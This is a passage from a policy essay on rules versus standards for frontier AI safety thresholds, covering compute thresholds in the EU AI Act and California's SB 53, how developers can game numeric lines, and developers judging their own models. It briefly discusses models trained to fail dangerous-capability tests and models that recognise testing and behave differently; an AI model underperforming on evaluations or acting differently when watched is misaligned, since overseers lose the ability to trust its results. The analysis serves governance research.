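If N rises, the left side grows, and the lawmaker should add detail until the cost of the next unit rises to match it. Faster obsolescence reduces the value of each added detail, so the lawmaker should write less. When both increase together, the result depends on which effect is stronger. Fon and Parisi associate this case with a booming area of law, a description that fits frontier AI well. The same tradeoff appears in the simpler formula, n = rL. Eight releases a year for 15 months and sixteen a year for seven and a half months both produce 10 uses, so a faster pace of releases doesn't strengthen the case for numeric thresholds if they expire proportionally faster.

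Their model may understate the problem for AI. In it, obsolescence makes a law less valuable to the people who follow it but doesn't reduce the saving in adjudication. A developer whose benchmark no longer distinguishes between AI models loses that saving too, because evaluators have to go back to expert opinion or build a new test.

The difficulty of legislating has a clearer effect, since a law that is hard to amend should contain less detail. Changing one article of a civil code can affect many others, so European countries amend their codes rarely and with large expert committees. A company policy is much easier to change. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect in just over three months in 2026. On this argument, detailed figures suit a developer's own framework better than a statute.

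Fon and Parisi conclude that laws should be more detailed when courts are specialised, based on the assumption that specialists save more from each extra detail. Diver's point about an agency's own officers suggests that the opposite can happen, because trained staff can often work with vague instructions. In Fon and Parisi's model, complexity has no definite effect on how detailed laws should be, because it makes both writing laws and judging cases harder.

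Fon and Parisi's historical evidence comes from counting articles in civil codes. The French code of 1804 had 387 articles on contracts and sales but only five on torts, which are wrongs such as negligently injuring someone. Roman law under Justinian had regulated torts in much more detail. Fon and Parisi explain that the industrial revolution kept producing new kinds of accident, which would have made detailed rules obsolete. As accidents became more predictable, the number of tort articles rose to 30 in the German code of 1900, then to 54 in the draft Israeli code and 62 in the draft European code, both from 2004.

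The explanation is plausible for torts, but the count of articles is weak evidence for the theory as a whole. One long article may contain more detail than five short ones, and Fon and Parisi fitted their explanations to history after the fact. They also claim that the law of agency, which governs people acting on behalf of others, became more detailed as economic life became more stable. The European draft has 48 articles on agency and the French code has 26, but the Israeli draft has only 14. Fon and Parisi call the evidence anecdotal and advise caution in using it to design new laws.

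### Revising rules and predicting standards

In his 1997 encyclopedia entry, Kaplow questioned the usual argument that standards suit changing conditions better than rules. A lawmaker who adopts a rule can revise it when new information arrives. The prospect of revision makes the rule less valuable, but it still guides people in the meantime. Legislatures often change their tax codes, and Kaplow saw no sign that negligence law, with its flexible standard, adapts any faster.

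Change also makes standards more expensive to follow. A judge can quietly give old words a new meaning, so people trying to predict the judge's decision must predict the new meaning too. Suppose rapid progress raises the cost of forecasting a judged criterion from $0.3 million to $0.5 million per release, and developers still find the forecast worth buying. The numeric threshold then saves $0.8 million per release instead of $0.6 million, and breaks even at 7.5 releases instead of 10. At eight releases a year, it would pay for itself within 13 months after all.

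The cost of a revision matters as much as its timing. At eight releases a year, the original threshold saves $5.2 million in 13 months, which is less than the $6 million it cost. But if the developer can reuse most of the research and set a new cut-off for $2 million, the second version saves another $5.2 million over the next 13 months. The two versions then cost $8 million and save $10.4 million. If the test itself no longer works and the second version also costs $6 million, the developer loses $1.6 million over the 26 months.

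Kaplow's argument is therefore strongest when a revision changes only a figure, such as a deadline or a cut-off score on a test that still distinguishes between models. It is weaker when a benchmark is saturated, because the developer must find a new measure and work out again how its scores relate to harm. Even then, a criterion that relies on judgment can change too, which makes planning harder. Anthropic changed its description of automated research four times between March 2025 and July 2026, so anyone planning a year ahead had to guess what the threshold would become as well as what the next model would be able to do.

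## Errors and gaming at a numeric line

Even a numeric threshold that stays useful for years will misclassify some models. A harmless model may score above it and a dangerous one below it. Developers may also have reasons to change a model, or how they test it, to get a lower score.

### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and congruence

The age limit for airline pilots is over-inclusive when it grounds a fit pilot of 61 and under-inclusive when it lets a pilot of 58 with a weak heart keep flying. Each error reduces what Diver called congruence, the fit between a command and its purpose.

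Changing the age limit reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A limit of 55 would ground more unfit pilots but also more fit ones. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the regulator needs more information about each pilot, as in Diver's tables.

Kaplow's point about judges with limited time applies here too, although lawyers often treat these errors as an inherent drawback of rules. A detailed table of test scores may sort models better than an executive who reads a short summary the day before a launch.

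This argument is weaker in a field that changes as fast as AI. The table can include only facts its author thought of, but even a hurried executive may notice that a new model works in an unforeseen way.

### Computing-power thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a very simple rule for AI, based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Article 51*, from a text of the AI Act consolidated to July 2026, sets the European Union's line at 10^25 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses 10^26, ten times as many, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

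| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties | The developer must publish a report on each new model; one with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| Models below the line | The Commission can designate them individually | Outside the definition |
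| Who can change the number | The Commission | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The European Commission can change the EU figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions adjusting the number and adding further thresholds.

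California's number is harder to change. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators replaced that power with an annual report containing recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify, which favours a measure like training compute.

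Fon and Parisi's model suggests keeping detail out of laws that are hard to amend, and an American precedent supports this. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A power to adjust the number would help when ordinary computers pass the threshold, but not when the measure becomes obsolete.

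### Why training compute is cheap to verify

A developer can work out its training compute before it starts. For most language models, a good approximation is six times the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

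That is almost four times the European line and well below California's. Meta had to choose both figures when it planned the run. In the cost model, finding out in advance how such a rule applies costs almost nothing, and a formal determination costs little more.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers are expected to know before training ends that they will cross the line, because they have to allocate the computing power well ahead, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office. California's definition includes developers that have started training and intend to use enough compute to cross its threshold.

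Training compute is easy to verify with access to a developer's records, but outsiders who rely on its public announcements can often only guess. When developers publish too little to calculate the figure directly, Epoch AI estimates the compute of some models from their benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

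### What the number misses

Regulators care about risk, but they use capability as a proxy for it and training compute as a proxy for capability. *Legal Considerations* warns that a measure two steps removed from its purpose can easily drift from it. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that a compute threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the line remain safe.

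Better algorithms weaken the second condition. Suppose they make computing power go 2.8 times as far each year, the estimate Anthropic used in 2025. A model that needs 10^26 operations today could then be matched in two years with about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Three months later, an equally capable model could fall below the European line as well.

Models also gain some capability from computing power used after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the main compute thresholds attach no duties to inference, the computing a model does when it answers questions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives the example of a model trained efficiently with 10^24 operations, which would normally use about 10^11 operations for each token it produces. A developer could use a thousand times as many by letting the model reason for longer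 or try many answers. This would make the model more capable without changing its training compute.

Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one that somebody else paid to train. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The first version of New York's frontier AI law covered distilled models, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026 to match California's text, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

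A more detailed rule can close some of these gaps. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, set a general line of 10^26 but a separate line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The second line was lower because a specialised biology model may be dangerous at a scale that would be harmless for a chatbot. Kaplow had this sort of precision in mind, though whoever writes the rule must first know which kinds of model need their own line.

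### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's list of models above the European compute threshold runs to mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts the number for 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many will exceed California's threshold.

| Line | Models on Epoch AI's list | Projected number |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 33, and 22 more that might be above it | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
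| 10^26 | 2, one of them a speculative estimate | About 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80; over 200 by the start of 2030 |

The list predates every current frontier model, so the true counts at the end of 2026 are certainly higher. Its two entries above 10^26 are Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI put at 1.5 × 10^26 but thought could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

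A leading model can also be above one legal line and below another. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship when it came out in August 2025. That estimate would put GPT-5 above the European line and below California's, but if the estimate is too low by a factor of just over 1.5, the model was above both.

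Maldonado treats the growing number of models above the line as over-inclusion. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden administration first used that line, and a definition meant for a handful of systems may soon cover hundreds. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many qualifying models or raise the line over time.

Whether these extra models are errors depends on the purpose of the law. If lawmakers want to watch the most advanced models because nobody yet knows what those can do, the line should rise as the frontier moves. If they want to prevent help with biological weapons, a model that can give such help is just as dangerous when two hundred others can do the same. California's law partly reflects both purposes. Its definition is supposed to track the frontier, and a line that rises with the frontier would leave out the models behind it. But the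 Legislature also found that those models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

### Measuring capability instead

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This definition would treat two equally capable models alike, even if one took a tenth of the compute to train. It would also exclude large models that pose no unusual danger, whose developers now pay for risk assessments and reports that achieve little.

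The main argument against basing a law on capability alone is that capability is hard to measure. *Legal Considerations* points out that nobody can determine a model's capabilities as objectively as its training compute, and that developers generally cannot measure them until after training. Such a law could still regulate release, but developers could not easily know before training which duties would apply. Regulators would also have to replace the tests as models became too capable for them.

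The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 combined a rule with a standard. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that "could reasonably be expected" to match what that much compute would have produced in 2024. The second clause addressed improvements in algorithms, but developers would have had to judge whether their models met it. The final version dropped that clause and excluded models that cost $100 million or less to train, which guarded against over-inclusion as computing became cheaper. The governor vetoed the bill.

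Ansari concludes that compute is useful for picking out models that may be highly capable, but insufficient by itself. This seems right, partly because the harm from an error depends on what crossing the line requires. Under SB 53, a developer wrongly covered by the threshold has to publish some documents, so over-inclusion does little harm. The same number would be a poor way to decide which models need expensive safeguards. European law already allows capability to be considered. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes compute as the most concrete of several ways to identify models with systemic risk.

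### How a safety margin can reverse the ranking

When a threshold decides which models get safeguards, its errors can cost far more than administering it. Suppose developers release 20 models, 4 of them dangerous. A false alarm, which means putting safeguards on a harmless model, costs $5 million. A miss, which means releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, costs $200 million. As in the earlier example, judging models one by one costs $0.8 million more per model than applying a number, or $16 million more for all 20.

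| Method | False alarms | Expected misses | Cost of false alarms ($ million) | Cost of misses ($ million) | Extra process cost ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric test | 4 | 1 | 20 | 200 | 0 | 220 |
| Judgment | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 16 | 126 |
| Numeric test with a lower cut-off | 8 | 0.2 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

Judgment is much cheaper than the first numeric test because it makes half as many errors of each kind. But if the developer lowers the cut-off as a safety margin, the numeric test becomes the cheapest option. Half of the 16 harmless models then get unnecessary safeguards, and the test makes more errors in total than either alternative, but it costs less because a miss costs 40 times as much as a false alarm. Adding the $6 million specification cost would raise the numeric totals to $226 million and $86 million without changing the ranking.

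With the other figures unchanged, the lower cut-off is cheaper than judgment only if a false alarm costs less than about $12.7 million. At $20 million per false alarm, the lower cut-off costs $200 million and judgment costs $156 million. A generous margin therefore makes much more sense for safeguards that hardly inconvenience users than for halting development.

Suppose evaluators are also cautious and require safeguards whenever they are in doubt, which leads to 5 false alarms and 0.1 expected misses. Judgment then costs 25 + 20 + 16 = $61 million, less than the numeric threshold with its margin. If one method is applied more cautiously than the other, comparing them mostly measures that difference in caution. A fair comparison therefore uses the best margin for each method and tests which one separates dangerous models from harmless ones well enough to justify its cost.

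The European line is a tenth of California's and works somewhat like a lower cut-off. It covers more harmless models but is less likely to miss a dangerous one that took relatively little compute to train. As the number of models grows, the same margin produces more false alarms.

### Stopping just short of the line

The error rates in the example hold only if developers do not react to the cut-off. But people who know exactly where a line is can aim for the safe side of it. In a 2010 study, the economist Emmanuel Saez checked whether incomes on American tax returns from 1960 to 2004 clustered where tax rates or credits change. For the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers, he found clear clustering at the income where the credit first reaches its maximum, but only among the self-employed. Employers report their staff's wages to the tax authority, but self-employed people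 report much of their own income, and Saez thought tax evasion could account for the pattern. A precise line is therefore easier to game when the people it applies to supply the number themselves, as AI developers do with training compute.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that combined high processing power with the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that had the same processing power but was legal to sell because its data rate was cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government dropped the data rate from its test and relied on measures of processing performance, which brought the A800 under the controls.

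There is no similarly well-known case of a developer keeping a training run just below a legal line. Outsiders would have trouble spotting one, because their estimates are often wrong by a factor of two and they could not tell a run of 9 × 10^24 operations from one of 11 × 10^24. The largest companies may also have little incentive to do this, since they have already built models above both lines and publish safety frameworks anyway. A smaller company close to the line for the first time has more to gain from staying below it.

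Such a company would have legal ways to stay below the threshold. One is model expansion, in which a developer uses a trained model as the starting point for a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that this saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute, and suggest halving the threshold for developers that do it, which in Europe would mean 5 × 10^24 operations. The lower threshold would cover developers that saved up to half of the compute. But a developer that saved 76 percent could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using 2.4 × 10^24, which is still below the reduced threshold.

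### Training to the test and testing weakly

A developer can also change a score without changing much else. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and released a different version for download. LMArena's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please voters.

Unlike Meta, which wanted a high score, a developer facing a dangerous-capability test would want a low one. The developer could train its model to refuse or fail questions like those in the test while leaving most of the dangerous knowledge intact. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the test is any good.

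Testing a model weakly, with fewer attempts, poorer tools or less time to reason, takes even less effort. This can happen unintentionally, as when some of Anthropic's early tests left out basic techniques. A written protocol can prevent some of it by specifying the number of attempts and the tools. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently, so a low score may be misleading even when evaluators test thoroughly.

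A small chance of gaming can outweigh the benefit of a margin. In the example, each of the 4 dangerous models has a 5 percent chance of slipping past the lower cut-off. If a developer makes sure that one does, expected misses rise from 0.2 to 1.15 and the total cost rises from $80 million to $270 million. The numeric test loses its advantage over judgment if the chance of such gaming is more than about one in four. Lowering the cut-off further may not help, because a developer that knows the new figure can aim below that too.

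That calculation optimistically assumes that nobody games the judgment. In a 2002 study by the accounting researchers Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley, 253 auditors at one large firm described 515 occasions when they believed a client was trying to manipulate its reported earnings. Managers tended to structure transactions to fit accounting standards that were precise, and to exploit the room for judgment in vague ones without restructuring the transactions. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers used the method that suited the standard.

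The study covers only the attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, so it cannot show which kind of standard leads to more manipulation overall. It does suggest that a company that would have trained its model to stay below a number might instead push for a favourable interpretation of the evidence if the criterion depended on judgment.

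## What happens when the developer judges itself

Developers have to prepare for a threshold long before anyone judges a model against it. How well they prepare depends on whether staff understand the requirement and can meet it in time. When the model is ready, most developers decide for themselves whether it crosses the threshold, even though they will have to pay for any safeguards that follow.

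### Clear targets and preparation

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's February 2026 policy, says the company's third level of safeguards led it to do work it would otherwise have neglected. The company had to make its models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers prioritized its screening classifiers largely because of the pressure to meet this requirement.

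Much of the remaining work was organisational. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who could have an exemption, and made sure partner companies offering the models used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is unsure whether this particular goal deserved so much effort, but thinks the episode shows that a safety framework can get a company to do difficult work.

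Staff disagreed about what the same level required for security. Some thought they had to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, while others thought the requirement excluded such insiders. Karnofsky considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available. He thinks the company would probably have met the easier one even without its controls on how fast data could leave the network, which had taken a lot of work. He considers those controls a reasonable bet, but thinks they may have distracted from many small, unglamorous improvements.

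The fourth level created much less urgency. Staff generally understood it to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought their models might well need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it so soon without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply for some time.

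Karnofsky concludes that a target should be ambitious but achievable. The fourth level was vague and extremely hard to reach, so we cannot tell from Anthropic's experience how much of the lost urgency came from the vagueness. A precise description of such a difficult goal would hardly have helped. In the cost model, early knowledge has value only if the developer can act on it. If adequate security takes five years to build and the threshold is two years away, a clearer threshold helps mainly by showing the developer that it will have to pause.

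Karnofsky also warns that staff who think a requirement unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) shows how this can happen even with well-meaning people. If a law bans noise above 100 decibels, a selfish neighbour will play music at 99. A considerate neighbour may do the same, because people have come to accept anything within the limit as polite. Staff with a precise list of security controls may likewise stop once they have finished it, even if a thief could still get in another way.

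### Too much care or too little

An uncertain requirement can make people either too careful or not careful enough. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when each happens. They assumed that a court sets the required level of care after people have acted, and that anyone who falls short pays for all the harm. Extra care then saves money by reducing the harm a person may have to pay for and by making a finding of liability less likely.

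Suppose a developer's model has an expected harm of $100 million, and a court is 40 percent likely to find the safeguards inadequate. Another safeguard would cost $5 million and reduce the expected harm by $5 million, so society neither gains nor loses from it. The developer's decision depends on how much the safeguard reduces the chance of liability.

| | Chance of liability with the safeguard | Expected payment without it | Expected payment with it | Saving |
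|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild uncertainty about the requirement | 35 percent | $40 million | $33.25 million | $6.75 million |
| Great uncertainty | 39 percent | $40 million | $37.05 million | $2.95 million |

If the developer has a fairly good idea of how much precaution the court will require, one safeguard can noticeably improve its chances of a favorable verdict. It will buy that safeguard and may go on to buy others that cost more than the harm they prevent. If the court could require almost any level of precaution, one safeguard makes little difference to the verdict, and the developer will not buy it.

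In general, let x be the riskiness of someone's conduct, L(x) the expected harm, and F(x) the chance of liability. L′ and F′ are the amounts by which harm and the chance of liability rise with a little more risk. At the level of risk that is best for society, people have a reason to be too careful if

F′L > (1 − F)L′

and not careful enough if the inequality goes the other way.

The effect of uncertainty also depends on how the penalty is calculated. If liable parties pay only for the harm beyond what acceptable conduct would have caused, a party that just misses the standard pays almost nothing, so it gains little by avoiding liability. Uncertainty then leads only to too little care. The traditional advice is to divide the penalty by the chance of punishment, which here means multiplying it by 2.5. Calfee and Craswell show that this can be far too much when liable parties pay for all the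 harm. In the example, a penalty of about 0.74 times the harm gives the developer the right incentive to buy the safeguard under mild uncertainty, and about 1.7 times the harm does so under great uncertainty.

Uncertainty about a legal standard can also be useful. In *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) consider people who must take "reasonable" care but do not know what is reasonable for the average person, so they guess partly from their own circumstances. People who find care easy assume that others do too, so they expect a strict standard and take more care, while people who find it hard expect a lenient standard and take less. The state can therefore use a vague standard to get more care from those who can provide it easily, without knowing who they are. A developer with an excellent security team might similarly expect outsiders to demand excellent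 security.

A standard works badly when people use their own conduct to judge what is dangerous. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci give the example of a penalty for "abnormally dangerous" activities. People who do dangerous things every day may think them normal and underestimate their chance of a penalty. Staff who work with powerful models every day could easily make the same mistake when judging whether a model gives "significant help" with a weapon.

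### Experiments on vague and precise commands

People also tend to interpret ambiguous information in their own favour. Korobkin expects this self-serving bias to make vague standards less effective, because drivers, for example, will usually think their own speed is reasonable. He based this on experiments in which people read the same lawsuit but took different sides.

In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of participants the file from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, the other played the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, 28 percent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 percent when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing which side they were on apparently affected how they read the evidence. A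 developer's evaluators almost always know which side they are on before they see any results.

Other experiments varied the instructions people received. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) asked people to edit a document, giving them either detailed or general instructions, with or without an appeal to good faith, and with or without monitoring. They expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to improve compliance but make the work worse. They found that people did better work with detailed instructions than with general ones, in a task where they needed guidance. Developers need guidance too, but nobody knows how to protect a model from a hostile state as well as the people who wrote the editing instructions knew what good editing looked like.

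*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments with chief financial officers. When the accounting standard was less precise, the officers were less likely to choose an aggressive accounting treatment, one that flatters the company, and they agreed more with one another. Under the more precise standard, aggressive reporting was less likely when the company had a strong audit committee, the part of a board that oversees a company's accounts.

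One plausible explanation is that an officer who has met an exact test feels safe, while one who relied on judgment worries that an auditor or a court will disagree. If so, the vague standard worked because someone else might judge the result, and a developer that makes its own determinations has much less to fear. The experiments may also be a poor guide to companies that care about the distant future. According to *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, earlier research on this question had examined only people with short-term incentives.

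### Why a developer may not declare a threshold crossed

Kaplow's cost model assumes that whoever applies a standard will interpret it to require what a well-researched rule would have required. A developer judging itself has reasons to reach a different answer, because it pays for the safeguards while the public suffers most of the harm if they are missing.

In an earlier example, safeguards cost $20 million and prevented $2 billion of expected harm if the model was dangerous, so they were worth having if the chance of danger was above 1 percent. Suppose the developer would bear a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. The safeguards would then be worth their cost to the developer only if the chance was above 10 percent. If the developer honestly estimated the chance at 5 percent, the safeguards would be worth having for society but not for the developer.

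The conflict grows with the cost of the safeguards. If declaring the threshold crossed led to a pause that cost $1 billion, society would want the pause whenever the chance that the model was dangerous was above 50 percent. The developer would lose money by making that declaration even if the model was certain to be dangerous, because its own share of the harm is only $200 million. A framework that requires very costly safeguards may therefore produce the least reliable determinations.

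Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have greatly damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky reports feeling enormous pressure there to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but an outsider would have trouble checking that.

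Developers sometimes decide against their immediate interest, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic did with its third level of safeguards. But OpenAI's evidence was unusually clear and Anthropic could afford the safeguards, so neither case shows what a developer would do if the evidence were ambiguous and the safeguards were ruinously expensive.

A numeric threshold does not remove the problem, because the developer's interests can affect more than the final decision.

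| Stage | With a numeric threshold | With a judged criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The developer picks an easy test or a high cut-off | The developer picks words that it can read narrowly |
| Testing | Staff test the model weakly | Staff test the model weakly or do not look for awkward evidence |
| Determination | Little room for choice once there is a score | Officers treat doubtful evidence as reassuring |
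| Revision | The developer raises the cut-off or replaces the test | The developer redefines the capability |

A number limits the developer's choices mainly at the determination stage. It also makes some kinds of favouritism easier to see. Korobkin notes that mistakes in applying a rule tend to be more obvious, and so easier to correct on appeal, than mistakes in applying a standard. A developer that raises a published cut-off from 50 to 70 percent a week before a launch must do so publicly. If its staff gradually start to require more before they count help as "significant", there may be no record of the change.

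Even a public revision can be hard to interpret. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, Anthropic narrowed the list of insiders that the level's security had to stop. If Karnofsky is right about how hard it is to stop the most capable insiders, this was a sensible correction. But a company that had failed to do the security work could have made the same change and given the same explanation.

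Korobkin describes hindsight bias, which makes people who know that an accident happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Courts may therefore be too strict with defendants whose conduct turned out badly. A developer evaluating its own model before release has no accident to look back on, so hindsight bias cannot offset its self-serving reading of the evidence.

### When only the developer knows what safeguards cost

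Regulators often do not know how much a safeguard will cost companies. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) found that a standard can help, because the regulator can watch what companies do before deciding what to require. The paper's main example was bank capital requirements, but its model also fits AI safeguards.

Suppose safeguards at each developer are worth $50 million to society. They cost some developers $10 million and others $100 million, and nobody knows what proportion of developers have low costs. The regulator must set the same requirement for everyone. If every proportion is equally likely, the expected cost per developer is $55 million, so the best rule requires nothing and produces no net gain.

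Under a standard, developers with low costs install the safeguards before the regulator decides, and the others wait. The regulator counts how many have installed them and requires safeguards from everyone if the share is above 55 percent. Some developers then have to add or remove safeguards, which costs each of them an extra $5 million. Even after this cost, the expected net gain is $7.6 million per developer. The gain falls to $4.6 million if the regulator starts with a better estimate of the share, because it then learns less from watching what developers do.

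This result depends on having many companies, each too small to influence the requirement. A single large developer can influence it by choosing not to prepare. Suppose its safeguards would provide $50 million of safety and would cost $10 million to build during training, or $55 million to add afterward. If the developer waits until the model is finished, the safeguards will cost more than they are worth, and a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will not require them. The developer can foresee this, so it does not prepare. It saves $10 million, while society loses safeguards that would have been worth five times that amount.

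A rule announced before training avoids the problem if the regulator will enforce it even against a developer that has not prepared. Kotowski and colleagues assume that it will, because failing to enforce its own rules may harm a regulator. A developer that writes its own threshold has less reason to enforce it. If the developer has not prepared, it can rewrite the requirement and truthfully say that compliance has become too expensive.

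Frontier AI is closer to the case with one large company than to the one with many small companies. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether safeguards were always too expensive or became so because the developer started late. Anthropic's fourth level may well have been unachievable from the start. The company would be more convincing if it had published its cost estimates and progress while the requirement was still in force.

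### Is a weaker promise more honest?

Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped the commitment to pause. This reduced the consequences of crossing a threshold, which partly addresses the developer's conflict of interest. When a model reaches the automated-research threshold, the company commits to pursuing goals on its published safety roadmap, which it describes as non-binding.

GovAI's assessment, which reflects its two authors' views rather than the organisation's, was mixed. They reacted badly at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. A pause would also have given others a credible warning, while a report that admits to unacceptable risk but justifies the release would attract less attention.

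After considering the alternatives, they became more favourable to Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly and publish more information. They valued the new Risk Reports because these cover some models that are only in internal use and explain why the company decided to proceed. One alternative was to keep the promise and pause, but Anthropic believed that it would then fall behind less careful competitors. The other was to keep the promise and rely on an escape clause, which let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. That would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little risk.

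The choice depends on how likely a developer is to carry out each promise. Suppose a pause would prevent $1 billion of harm, but the company would admit to crossing the threshold in only 1 case out of 10. The promise to pause is worth $100 million. Milder safeguards that prevent $200 million of harm, and that the company would adopt in 9 cases out of 10, are worth $180 million. The stricter promise is better only if the company would honour it more than 18 percent of the time. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier developer would pause for long because of such a policy, and the GovAI assessment had already called it unlikely that Anthropic would.

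Firmer commitments can still make sense if they are easy enough to keep. GovAI suggests minimum staffing or spending on the roadmap's safety goals, or board approval before the company deploys a model above a certain capability level. A spending minimum would be a true rule. Anyone with access to the accounts could check it, and the company would have little to gain from misjudging a model's abilities, although it could spend the money badly. The board approval requirement would still depend on someone determining that a model had reached the relevant level.

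GovAI researchers also criticised the new policy for relying on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. It promised an independent review of a report only if the model was "highly capable" and the company judged that it had removed a significant amount from the report. A "highly capable" model was one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields.

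### Outside assessors

Developers have since given outsiders more access than these policies required. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six members of METR's staff had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

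OpenAI followed in November with agreements for assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Assessors who can publish their findings make it riskier for a developer to misjudge its own model. Suppose a developer would save $50 million by wrongly deciding that a model was below a threshold. If assessors have a 30 percent chance of discovering and publishing the mistake, the decision is unprofitable when exposure would cost the developer more than about $167 million. If redactions halve that chance, exposure would have to cost more than about $333 million. Limits on what assessors may publish can therefore greatly weaken the deterrent, even if the assessors see everything.

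A developer that releases five frontier models a year has a new one about every ten weeks, so a report that arrives three months late may describe a model that the company has already replaced. The scope of an agreement can also leave gaps. For example, assessors who examine only a developer's monitoring cannot contradict what it decides about biological weapons.

A bank cannot choose its government examiners or ask them to leave, but Anthropic chose METR and let it in voluntarily. Assessors who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to embarrass it, even if nobody interferes with their reports. The determination also remains with Anthropic rather than METR.

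Independent reviewers are hard to find in such a small field. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. A reviewer could therefore have a conflict of interest without owning any shares. He also sees a risk for the developer, which would find it hard to answer an unreasonable criticism in public if the evidence behind it were secret. Researchers at GovAI accept that few established reviewers exist, but think that a firm commitment to hire them would encourage more organisations to take up the work.

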